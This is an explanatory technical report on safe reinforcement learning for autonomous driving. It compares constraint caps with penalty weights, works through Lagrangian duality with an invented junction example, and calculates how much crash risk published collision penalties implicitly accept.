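# Setting Constraint Caps and Penalty Weights in Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving

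## How a driving policy is trained with rewards, costs and a cap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. In autonomous driving, the program controls a car, usually a simulated one, and the score rises as the car makes progress. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate number, the cost, which rises with crashes and other hazards, and it limits how much cost the car may accumulate. Developers must choose that limit and how much each hazard adds to the cost. These choices affect whether the trained car waits at gaps it could have used or drives into gaps that are too small.

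### Merging from a ramp

Joining a highway from a ramp is a small task that contains every element of the problem. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulates this task in highway-env, a simulator of simple multi-lane roads. The controlled car starts on a one-lane ramp, 80 metres before a 70-metre merge zone. Vehicles start at 17 to 27 metres per second, and the program makes two decisions a second, so at those speeds it makes five to eight decisions in the merge zone.

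Before each decision, the program observes the lengthwise and sideways distance to every vehicle it tracks on the main road, and that vehicle's relative speed. It then picks one of five actions: move left, move right, accelerate, slow down or carry on. A conventional controller turns that choice into steering and acceleration. The policy, written π, is the learned rule for choosing an action from an observation. In practice it is a neural network that gives each action a probability. One attempt at the merge is an episode, which in training ends when the car reaches its goal or hits something. Li and colleagues had the program collect half a million steps of experience.

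After every action the simulator returns a reward. In this task the reward has a fixed term for safety, a fixed term for completing the merge, and a speed term: 0.1 when the car keeps close to the average speed of the traffic, and −0.5 when it drives much faster or slower. A single reward is a poor guide, since braking now may cost a little and save the merge three seconds later. Training therefore aims at the expected return, the average total reward over an episode:

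J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward after the first decision, r₁ the reward after the second, and so on. E is the average over many episodes, which differ because the traffic differs and because the policy picks its actions partly at random. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of safe reinforcement learning algorithms for driving, sets γ to 0.99. With that value, at two decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts 0.82 times as much as the same reward now.

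Such a problem is formally called a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state of the road depends only on the present state and action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption in full.

### A penalty in the reward, or a cost with a cap

Nothing so far obliges the car to be safe beyond whatever the reward happens to contain. One remedy is to subtract hazards from the reward. If J_C(π) is the expected total cost of a policy, training then maximises

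J_R(π) − w · J_C(π)

where w is the penalty weight, a fixed number. The merging reward in *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) is of this kind. It subtracts the number of collisions times one weight, and the time that vehicles spend below a minimum speed times another. The first weight makes caution pay and the second makes waiting expensive, so the behaviour of the trained cars depends on the ratio between them.

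Ending an episode early can also act as a penalty. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards a policy for the percentage of the route it completes, up to 100 points. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the episode, so a car that crashes halfway along the route loses 1 point directly and the chance to earn about 50 more.

The other remedy keeps hazards out of the reward and turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

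maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γ_c c₁ + γ_c² c₂ + … ]

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose average total cost is at most d. Here c₀ is the cost after the first decision and c₁ the cost after the second. The factor γ_c discounts later costs and can differ from the reward discount γ, as in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026). The cap is d, but notation varies. Li and colleagues call it a cost limit and write it as η, while *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses d_th and the term "constraint threshold".

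The designer decides what counts as a cost. Zhang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to any step in which the car collides or leaves the road, and 0 to all other steps. Li and colleagues also assign a cost to dangerous situations that have not yet led to a crash. For example, the car can hardly merge when another vehicle in the target lane is within 5 metres and moving at nearly the same speed, so this situation has a cost.

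How much does the separate cost buy? The Hamilton-Jacobi paper argues that shaping the reward is not enough for collision avoidance, because it gives no formal guarantee against catastrophe. Li and colleagues add that a policy can have the best weighted sum without having the best safety term. Both points are fair, but a cap of this kind guarantees less than the word suggests. It applies to an average, so some trips may go well over it as long as others stay under, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly distinguish it from a stricter rule that limits the cost of every single decision. Yan and colleagues note that policies under such constraints can still commit violations, especially early in training or in traffic unlike the training traffic. The firmer advantage is that the designer states a tolerable amount of hazard directly, instead of guessing which weight will produce it. (Under certain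 conditions each cap corresponds to some weight, as the next section explains.)

In practice the two remedies overlap. Li and colleagues keep a safety term in the reward alongside the capped cost. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026), a study of several cooperating cars that merge together, does the same, so a collision both lowers the reward and counts toward the cap.

Many algorithms look for a policy that keeps the cost within the cap by maximising J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). The multiplier λ acts as a penalty weight, except that the algorithm raises it while the cost is above the cap. The table shows which numbers a person chooses and which result from training.

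| Quantity | Set by | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, d | Designer | 0.1 for most algorithms in Zhang and colleagues; 75 in Teng and colleagues |
| Penalty weight, w | Designer | 1 for a collision in Jaeger and colleagues |
| Component weights | Designer | 2 for a crash and 2 for leaving the road in Keswani and Bhattacharyya |
| Policy, π | Training | The numbers inside the neural network |
| Multiplier, λ | Training, from a starting value the designer picks | Starts at 0 in Zhang and colleagues and at 1 in Li and colleagues |

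The caps of 0.1 and 75 cannot be compared directly because they limit costs that count different things. The equal weights in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) imply that driving off the road is exactly as bad as hitting a pedestrian. The multiplier adjusts automatically, but a person chooses its starting value and its step size, which controls how fast it changes. Li and colleagues use a step size ten times that of Zhang and colleagues.

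### The simulators

Researchers run nearly all of these experiments in simulation, and the choice of simulator limits which hazards can occur. Highway-env offers simple roads and rule-driven traffic, and the policy usually picks whole manoeuvres such as a lane change. MetaDrive is a lightweight simulator with more realistic vehicle dynamics, in which the policy steers and accelerates directly and receives readings like those of a laser scanner. CARLA provides three-dimensional towns with camera images, traffic lights, pedestrians and cyclists, but it is slower. Jaeger and colleagues report that resetting one of its standard driving tests can take up to a minute.

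The Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan contain recordings of real traffic that a simulator can replay around the learning car. Keswani and Bhattacharyya loaded 5,000 recorded scenes from each into MetaDrive for training and kept another 1,000 for validation. Replay provides real road layouts and traffic patterns, but designers must decide how the other vehicles should respond to a car that was absent from the recording. Jaeger and colleagues tested their nuPlan policy both with traffic that reacts to the car and with traffic that repeats its recorded motion regardless.

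### Too cautious or not safe enough

A policy is over-conservative when it gives up more progress than the safety gain is worth. It is insufficiently safe when the rate or severity of harm exceeds a stated standard. Both definitions require judgement, which measurements can inform but not replace.

The signs of excessive caution are a low success rate, long waits and stalls, and papers define each of these differently. Li and colleagues count a merge as successful if the car reaches its goal with a total cost below 0.5. Teng and colleagues require every ramp vehicle to merge and no vehicle to crash. They measure merging time only in successful episodes, so a policy that usually fails to merge can still have a short merging time. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a study in CARLA, a car counts as stuck after more than 90 seconds below 1 kilometre per hour.

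The basic safety measure is the crash rate, per episode or per kilometre. A common measure of crash severity is the speed at impact, which *DriveMind* (2025) averages over all collisions. Many papers also measure near misses using the time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found 95 metrics in work on CARLA alone, so two papers that both report "safety" may have measured different things.

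Stalling is often more a side effect of training than a preference for safety. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with a popular older reward function that rewards a car for holding the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Some of the policies learned to stay stopped through the green light and collect the same reward at the next red. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes another cause. Early in training, a policy crashes far more often than it reaches its destination, so nearly all the feedback on accelerating is negative, and the policy accelerates less before it has learned to steer well.

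### What one average conceals

A policy can have a low crash rate per episode because the car hardly moves. In *DriveVLM-RL*, a policy whose only reward was −1 for a collision crashed in 8 percent of training episodes but covered only 14 metres per episode. Another policy, trained on a reward written by a language model, crashed in 93 percent of episodes but drove about 1,280 metres in each. Dividing crashes by distance reverses their order, giving roughly six crashes per kilometre for the first policy and 0.7 for the second. The paper's own per-kilometre measure shows a larger gap, 131 against 0.81.

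Teng and colleagues had the same problem in dense traffic. Their best method crashed in under 5 percent of episodes but completed the merge in only 31 percent. In the remaining 64 percent or so, the cars neither crashed nor completed the merge, which the crash rate alone does not show.

A policy can also have a lower average cost than another and still crash more often. Li and colleagues tested two standard algorithms without a cap, PPO and SACD, in medium traffic. PPO had an average cost of 0.03 against 0.25 for SACD, but it collided in 1.8 percent of episodes against 0.8 percent. The cost covers risky situations as well as collisions, so a policy that avoids most risky situations can have a low cost even if it collides more often. With 400 test episodes, the difference is about seven crashes against three and may be partly due to chance, but a low cost does not establish a low crash rate.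 Averages can also hide how severe crashes are. During training, *DriveVLM-RL* logged impact speed at every step and entered zero whenever there was no crash. The resulting averages are as low as 0.004, and readers can learn almost nothing from them about how hard the car hits.

Some papers deliberately combine safety and progress in one score. The driving score in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) is a weighted average of the success rate and the speed as a fraction of the maximum. With equal weights, a policy that succeeds in 90 percent of trips at 50 percent of maximum speed scores 0.7, and so does one that succeeds in 60 percent of trips at 80 percent of maximum speed.

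CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested it with two parked cars that they moved closer together until no car could pass between them safely. When the gap was too narrow, the driving system SimLingo hit a parked car in all twelve runs and averaged 52.2 points, while three systems that stopped every time averaged 37.8 to 40.6. Another system that hit a parked car in all twelve runs got only 36.1, so the score does not always favour contact, but it cannot distinguish a correct stop from a failure to finish.

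Bulat and colleagues instead label each situation beforehand as one where the car should go or one where it should stop. This makes over-conservatism measurable, because a stop counts against the car only where the way was clear. Their summary score averages the share of clean passes where passing was possible and the share of stops where it was not. A car that always stops scores 0.5, as does one that never stops but gets through every open gap without contact, so telling them apart requires looking at the two shares separately.

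## How a cap and a penalty weight correspond

In theory, a designer can choose from the same range of policies by setting either a cap or a penalty weight. Each cap has a matching weight, which measures how much reward is lost per unit when the cap is tightened slightly. But one weight can match many caps, and there may be no weight that makes the highest-reward policy within a cap the only optimal policy. An invented junction with four policies shows how this happens.

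### Four ways to cross a junction

A car waits to turn onto a busy road. Policy C pulls into almost any gap, policy B accepts fewer gaps, and policy A accepts fewer still. Policy D never pulls out and gives up after a minute. The designer minimises the average time plus w times the crash rate, where w is a penalty weight in seconds per crash.

| Policy | Average time | Trips with a crash | Weights that select it (seconds per crash) |
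|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 s | 2% | Below 133 |
| B | 8 s | 0.5% | 133 to 1,000 |
| A | 12 s | 0.1% | 1,000 to 48,000 |
| D (gives up) | 60 s | 0 | Above 48,000 |

The limits in the last column are the weights at which two neighbouring policies score the same. B scores 8 + 0.005w and A scores 12 + 0.001w, and these are equal when 0.004w = 4, or w = 1,000.

Behaviour changes only at these critical values. Raising w from 900 to 1,100 cuts crashes to a fifth and adds four seconds to every trip, but raising it further to 40,000 changes nothing. A designer who tunes the weight by trial may therefore see no effect for a long time and then a sudden change. With more policies to choose from, the steps would usually be smaller, but at this junction no weight makes a crash rate of 0.3% the unique optimum.

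### The multiplier as a price

Suppose the designer instead caps the crash rate at 0.3%. Of the four policies, A and D meet the cap, and A is faster. The car can do better than A by choosing A or B with equal probability on each trip. It then crashes on 0.3% of trips and takes 10 seconds on average.

To find the weight that matches this cap, move the cap into the objective. Charge a price λ, zero or positive, for each unit of cost above the cap, and pay the same price for each unit below it:

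L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

This is the Lagrangian, and λ is the multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian selects the same policies as using a penalty weight of w = λ.

It remains to find the right λ. For any policy within the cap, J_C(π) − d is zero or negative, so L(π, λ) is at least as large as J_R(π). The highest value of L over all policies is therefore never below the best reward that the cap allows. Every λ gives such an upper bound, and the dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest one. At the junction, the reward is minus the time, the cost is the crash rate and d is 0.003:

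| λ | L for D | L for A | L for B | L for C | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −58.5 | −11 | −9 | −14.5 | −9 |
| 1,000 | −57 | −10 | −10 | −23 | −10 |
| 2,000 | −54 | −8 | −12 | −40 | −8 |

The lowest bound is −10, at λ = 1,000, and it equals the reward of the coin toss.

The best λ is also the reward gained per unit of extra cost when the cap loosens slightly. If the designer loosens the cap from 0.3% to 0.4%, the car can follow B on three quarters of its trips, and the average time falls from 10 to 9 seconds. Over a thousand trips, that means one more crash and 1,000 seconds saved, so the best λ is 1,000 seconds per crash.

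| Cap on crashes | Best policy | λ, in seconds per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.1% | Mix of D and A | 48,000 |
| Between 0.1% and 0.5% | Mix of A and B | 1,000 |
| Between 0.5% and 2% | Mix of B and C | 133 |
| Above 2% | C | 0 |

A cap of 0.05% falls in the first row and gives an even mix of D and A with an average time of 36 seconds, so the car abandons half its trips. At a cap of exactly 0.1%, the best policy is A alone, which is also optimal for any λ from 1,000 to 48,000.

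If the weight that corresponds to a cap is zero, the cap makes no difference, because the fastest policy already meets it. If the designer removes D because the car must make the turn, no policy meets a cap of 0.05%, and the bound falls without limit as λ grows. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, interpret λ this way for highway driving, with a separate multiplier for each state. A value of zero means the state is safe, a finite value means it is on the boundary, and an infinite value means the constraint cannot be met.

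### When the match is exact

At the junction, the lowest upper bound equals the best reward. In many optimisation problems the two differ, and the difference is called the duality gap. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the cap (Slater's condition). The result is surprising because convexity is the usual reason for a gap to vanish, and reward and cost are not convex functions of the policy. Altman had earlier shown, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, that two linear programs for such problems have no gap between them, again under conditions.

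The proof represents a policy by its occupancy measure, which gives, for every state and action, the share of all decisions in which the car is in that state and chooses that action, with later decisions discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. Averaging the shares of two policies gives the shares of a third policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, constructs this third policy by choosing each action in each state in proportion to its averaged share.

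So if one policy is best under a strict cap and another under a loose one, some policy meets the cap halfway between the two and earns at least the average of the two policies' rewards. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cap, which means that each equal loosening adds no more reward than the one before. At the junction, the reward gained per unit of loosening falls from 48,000 to 1,000, then to 133 and finally to 0. If Slater's condition holds, a standard theorem of convex analysis then implies that the duality gap is zero.

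Driving problems do not always meet these conditions. A cap of zero on crashes violates Slater's condition, because no policy can have fewer than zero crashes. This causes no problem at the junction, where any weight above 48,000 selects D, but in a problem with infinitely many levels of caution, there may be no finite weight that matches a cap of zero. The proof by Paternain and colleagues also uses one discount factor for both reward and cost. Fischer and colleagues use a separate factor for cost, so a single set of shares no longer determines both totals.

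A neural network can represent only some policies, which creates a small duality gap. Paternain and colleagues bound this gap by the product of the network's approximation error, 1/(1 − γ) (100 when γ is 0.99), and a factor that grows with the multiplier. The guarantee is therefore weakest for tight caps, where the multiplier is large. They also concede that most networks in use output only the mean of an action, and sometimes its variance. Such a policy cannot choose randomly between braking and pulling out, because it can only spread its actions around a single value.

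The researchers tested the theory on a grid with two bridges. The short route crossed an unsafe bridge, and the constraint required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. The agent learned to take the safe detour, and the gap almost disappeared when they solved the inner problem exactly. When they made the policy coarser by grouping neighbouring squares, the gap grew, and with the coarsest policy, the agent could not learn a successful route.

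The result can also fail if the cap must limit more than the average cost under a single model of traffic. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a duality gap when the constraint must hold over a range of possible transition probabilities. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

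### When the best policy tosses a coin

When the gap is zero, the right weight can be used to calculate the best achievable reward, but training with that weight may not find the best policy. At w = 1,000, A, B and every mixture of the two score the same. Training may therefore return B alone, which crashes on 0.5% of trips and breaks the 0.3% cap, or A alone, which is two seconds slower than necessary. A slightly higher weight selects A and a slightly lower one selects B, so no weight singles out the even mix. Merging several scores into one is called scalarization, and the blog post calls the belief that the right weight is enough the "scalarization fallacy".

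Two years after proving the zero gap, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues made the same point in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their example, an agent moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two of them and as much time as possible at the third. The best policy tosses a fair coin at every step. If the weights on the two required places are both below 1, the agent spends as much time as it can at the third place. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that place forever. If both equal 1, all policies score the same, so the weights don't determine which one the agent follows.

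A designer may still say, as Paternain and colleagues do, that a cap and a weight trace out the same set of trade-offs. For every cap, there is a weight at which the best policy that satisfies the cap also maximizes the penalized objective. But policies that violate the cap may maximize that objective equally well.

The blog post cites a result from Eitan Altman's textbook that, for finite problems with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. With a single cap on crashes, the car would need to choose randomly in at most one borderline situation. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a version of this result for long-run averages, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a related one for discounted totals.

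Randomising in even one such situation may be hard to defend. The blog post lists autonomous driving among the applications where it is hard to get people to accept randomisation, because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers would let engineers reproduce what the car did, but after a crash the manufacturer would still have to explain why the car drew B on that trip.

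Calvo-Fullana and colleagues meet the requirements without finding the randomised policy. Their method, state augmentation, gives the policy the current λ as an extra observation and trains it to respond well to every value. The system keeps adjusting λ while in use, raising it when the agent falls behind on a requirement and lowering it when the agent is ahead. The agent switches between policies that would each fail the task alone, but its long-run average meets every requirement, and its reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In their three-place example, the agent alternated between a policy of always leaving a place and one of always staying there, and the average was exactly one third.

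If the method were applied to the junction with one update per trip and a cap of 0.3%, a crash would raise λ by about as much as 330 trips without a crash would lower it. The car would drive cautiously after a crash and switch back to B after enough uneventful trips. An average cap permits this awkward behavior because it limits only the total number of crashes.

A cap on an average also makes the best action in one situation depend on unrelated situations. In the blog post's example, each run starts on the left or the right. Moving from left to right earns a reward but counts against the constraint, while starting on the right adds slack. If half of all runs start on the left, the best policy always moves. If 80% do, it moves only a quarter of the time, although nothing about the left position has changed. But with a fixed weight, the best action in a state depends only on what can happen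 from there on.

The second property is close to Bellman's principle of optimality. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy under constraints on expected frequencies can violate that principle. A car that obeys one cap over all its trips may therefore take more risk at a junction because its other trips are safe.

### Policies in a dent

If the designer rules out coin tosses, weights have the further limitation that they can miss a policy worth considering. A policy E that takes 11 seconds and crashes on 0.3% of trips would be faster than A and safer than B, so neither makes it redundant. Its score, 11 + 0.003w, is worse than A's for every w above 500 and worse than B's for every w below 1,500. Every weight falls in at least one of those ranges, so no weight selects E.

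On a graph with crash rate on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, each policy is a point. Points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and a higher weight makes the line steeper. Minimising the score means sliding the line towards the lower left as far as it can go while still touching a point. In that position, it can touch only the outer corners of the set. E lies above the segment that joins A and B, so the line always reaches A or B last.

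*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the Pareto front as the set of policies that no other policy matches or beats on every objective, and the convex hull as the set of policies that are optimal for some set of weights. Among the policies that don't use a coin toss, E is on the Pareto front but not in the convex hull.

Randomising between A and B removes the dent. An even mix of the two has the same crash rate as E and is a second faster, so a designer who accepts randomised policies doesn't need E. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves more generally that weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may randomise, but can miss some when they may not.

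In principle, a cap selects E, the fastest of the five fixed policies within 0.3%. In practice, algorithms that adjust a multiplier may miss E because they also work by maximising weighted sums. Without coin tosses, the duality gap also returns, since the best reward is −11 and the lowest upper bound is still −10. Exact search is hard too. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast on all large problems.

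### Which number should the designer set?

The main argument for caps is that people can state them in units they understand. An engineer or a regulator can discuss a requirement such as "at most one crash in 200 trips". To get the same result with a weight, the designer would have to know to set it between 133 and 1,000, a range that depends on the times and crash rates of policies that nobody has trained yet. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state that there is no invertible map from a safety specification to the correct weight that can be checked before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, describe the same difficulty in driving. They set their cap at 0.001, which they interpret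 as a limit on the probability of a violation.

Caps also stay valid when someone rescales the reward. Suppose an engineer starts measuring time in tenths of a second and leaves the penalty weight at 5,000. That weight used to select A, but it now equals only 500 seconds per crash, so it selects B and the crash rate rises fivefold. A cap of 0.3% still gives the same mix as before, with a λ ten times as large. If the engineer rescales the cost, however, the cap must change with it.

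However, a cap gives no credit for reducing the crash rate below it. Suppose we set the cap at 0.5% and add a policy F to the original four, which takes 8.1 seconds and crashes on 0.1% of trips. F is almost as fast as B and crashes a fifth as often, and it is the best choice with a penalty weight of 1,000. Under the cap, the best choice is instead a mix of F and the reckless C that averages 7.7 seconds and crashes on the full 0.5% of trips allowed, which is five times as often as F for a saving of less than half a second.

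Ray and colleagues answer that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the cap should be set there. This is plausible for a following distance, where an extra 50 metres adds little. It is much less plausible for crashes, since halving a small crash rate still prevents half the crashes. Their rule for comparing trained agents is also harsh near the cap, because any agent that breaks the cap ranks below every agent that meets it. With a cap of 0.3%, a car that crosses in 8 seconds and crashes on 0.31% of trips would rank below one that never crosses. Among agents that meet the cap, they do count a lower cost as an advantage.

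A cap also ignores what is sacrificed to meet it. Suppose abandoning a trip is really as bad as a ten-minute wait. D then counts as 600 seconds, and a weighted sum selects it only if the weight exceeds 588,000 seconds per crash, so a designer with a weight of 50,000 would now get A instead of D. The 0.05% cap still makes the car abandon half its trips, and the average wait, counted this way, is 306 seconds instead of 36.

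Setting separate caps for separate places can also waste time. A second, equally busy junction might have a 0.3% cap, at which preventing one more crash adds 500 seconds of total waiting time. Loosening the first junction's cap to 0.4% would save one second per trip there, and tightening the second's to 0.2% would add half a second per trip. The number of crashes would stay the same and the total waiting time would fall. A single weight for both junctions, or one cap on their combined crashes, would avoid the waste.

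Neither the cap nor the penalty weight helps with a hazard that the cost leaves out. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that a separate cost is easier to carry over to new tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the machine is doing.

A designer who chooses either the cap or the penalty weight can use the other to check that choice. At the junction, the 0.3% cap corresponds to a λ of 1,000, which makes one crash equivalent to about 17 minutes of waiting, added up over many trips. Under the 0.05% cap, one crash is equivalent to more than 13 hours. A designer who finds 17 minutes far too little for a crash has a reason to tighten the 0.3% cap, even if it sounded strict at first.

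## How much risk a fixed collision penalty accepts

A penalty weight sets how many points of reward a crash subtracts, but few people can judge whether 100 points is a lot. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) converts the penalty into kilometres per crash by calculating how often a car can crash before its average score falls below that of a car that stays parked. A designer can do this calculation by hand before any training.

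### From points to kilometres

The test uses three trips. In the first the car stays parked, in the second it reaches its destination, and in the third it crashes halfway. Call their total scores G_parked, G_success and G_crash. If a policy succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and staying parked score equally when

G_parked = p · G_success + (1 − p) · G_crash

Take an invented reward that gives 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a trip that crashes, on a route of 5 km. Then 10p = 100(1 − p), so p = 0.909, or ten successful trips for every crash. The ten trips cover 50 km and the crashed one adds 2.5 km, which makes one crash per 52.5 km. In general,

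kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

Under this reward, a car that crashes every 60 km scores higher than a parked one. If the designer wants driving to score higher than parking only above 800,000 km per crash, the penalty must rise to nearly 1.6 million points, because a car at that threshold completes about 160,000 trips per crash and earns 10 points for each.

The result depends on how the reward function scores a stationary car, and many reward functions subtract points for standing still. At one point per second, a car that waits 100 seconds loses as many points as it would in the crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a case from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road. The car may score higher by driving into the obstacle, because the penalties for waiting eventually exceed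 the collision penalty.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because the test compares driving with not driving, and most decisions on the road concern smaller differences. In the invented case, the car loses 110 points in a crash, the 100-point penalty plus the 10 points it would have earned. If it loses 0.1 points for each second of delay, it gains by accepting an extra crash risk of up to 1 in 1,100 to save a second. If it loses 0.01 points, the limit is 1 in 11,000. Two rewards can therefore have the same kilometres per crash and still produce very different behaviour at a junction.

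### Nine rewards from 2017 to 2020

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. For the nine whose necessary scores they could calculate, they first applied a simpler check, the preference test, which only requires that a trip with a crash halfway score lower than staying parked. Seven of the nine rewards failed. A reward can fail when the points for the first half of the route outweigh the collision penalty, so that driving scores higher than staying parked even if a crash is certain.

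The other two rewards passed the preference test, but none of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for such a teenager would have earned more reward by driving than by parking. That estimate counts only crashes reported to the police, whereas a simulator can register every contact, so the true gap is probably smaller, but it would have to be smaller by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion. Knox and colleagues exempt one of the nine from comparison with real roads because its task was a racing video game.

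These results describe the rewards and don't directly measure how often the trained cars crashed. A poor reward can still produce a careful car if careful driving is also the fastest way to collect points. The survey found that all eight teams that explained their method had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily, which establishes that the published numbers were not based on anyone's view of acceptable risk.

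### Three rewards from 2026

The same calculation works for newer rewards. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) train policies in which one network drives all the cars in a scene. Reaching the goal earns 1 point. A collision subtracts 0.5 points in their simple reward. In their complex reward, it subtracts 3 points plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) use the same goal reward, and their setting for a careful driver uses the same collision formula as the complex reward.

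This report calculated the figures in the table below from the two papers' published rewards; neither paper reports them. The calculation assumes that a parked car scores 0, that the car travels and crashes at 9 metres per second, and that the collision penalty applies once. It leaves out the small reward terms for comfort and lane position. The assumed trips last 9 seconds for the first paper and 20 seconds for the second, which gives routes of about 80 and 180 metres.

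| Reward | Points for a crash | Crash rate at which parking scores the same | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distelzweig and colleagues, simple | −1.4 | 42% of trips | 0.15 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, complex | −3.9 | 20% of trips | 0.35 |
| Rowe and colleagues, careful driver | −3.9 | 20% of trips | 0.8 |

All three rewards pass the preference test, which most of the older ones failed, but they accept far more frequent crashes than the invented reward, which accepts one every 52.5 km. This is partly because the routes are short, and an 80-metre trip earns the same point as a 5 km trip would. The assumption that the penalty applies only once also matters for Rowe and colleagues, who halt a crashed car and leave it in the scene. If the penalty applied again at every remaining step, a crash halfway through would subtract about 100 points, and the accepted rate would fall to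 roughly one crash every 19 km.

The trained cars crashed much less often than these limits allow. With the simple reward, the policy of Distelzweig and colleagues caused a collision in 4 percent of difficult scenes when the other cars followed a standard rule-based model and in 21 percent when they replayed recorded motion, both below 42 percent. This is expected because every avoided crash raises the score, so a car gains nothing by crashing as often as the limit allows.

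The penalty's size may also affect collisions less than the test suggests. Distelzweig and colleagues cut the fixed part of the collision penalty from 3 to 0.3 in a network that receives the reward weights as an input. At 9 metres per second, that reduces the whole penalty from 3.9 to 1.2 points and raises the limit from 20 to 45 percent of trips. The measured rate of at-fault collisions rose only from 3.7 to 4.9 percent.

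The speed term addresses an objection from Abouelazm and colleagues that a constant penalty treats a minor bump like a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. They discuss a formula that multiplies the penalty by the squared speed plus 0.5. Between 5 and 50 km/h, that formula raises the penalty about eightyfold, while the simple reward of Distelzweig and colleagues raises it only threefold. Impact energy grows a hundredfold over the same range, so the simple reward penalizes fast crashes lightly relative to their energy.

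### Why not simply raise the penalty?

A penalty of 1.6 million points causes problems both early and late in training. Early on, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred averages about −16,000 points per trip, and one that crashes on one trip in a thousand averages about −1,600. Both score far below a parked car, even though the second crashes a tenth as often. The easiest way to improve the score is therefore to stop driving, and a stopped car collects no experience from which to learn to drive better.

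Late in training, crashes become too rare for the algorithm to learn from. Jaeger and colleagues trained their CARLA policy on 300 million steps at ten steps a second, which is about 137,000 km at the final policy's average speed of 16.4 km/h. A car that crashes once per 800,000 km would probably finish the run without a crash, so the algorithm could not distinguish it from a car that crashes half as often. Larger runs include more crashes. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, a system called GigaFlow accumulated 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, enough for about 2,000 crashes at that rate.

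Rare crashes make the average score very noisy. If one trip in 160,000 loses 1.6 million points, the standard deviation of a single trip's score is about 4,000 points. The algorithm would need 16 million trips to estimate the average to within about one point, which is a tenth of the score for a successful trip.

A crash can also weaken the learning signal from other samples in the same batch. Many implementations, including that of Jaeger and colleagues, rescale the estimated advantages of actions so that each batch has a standard deviation of 1. If one sample among 16,384 has a loss of 1.6 million, the standard deviation before rescaling is 12,500. Rescaling shrinks a difference of 10 points between two ordinary actions to less than 0.001.

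Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to keep a heavy collision penalty from teaching the car not to move. Training can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or the designer can start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. In the second case, the light penalty is reward shaping, a temporary aid to learning, and the definition of good driving stays the same. Knox and colleagues reject making the light penalty permanent just because it was needed early in training.

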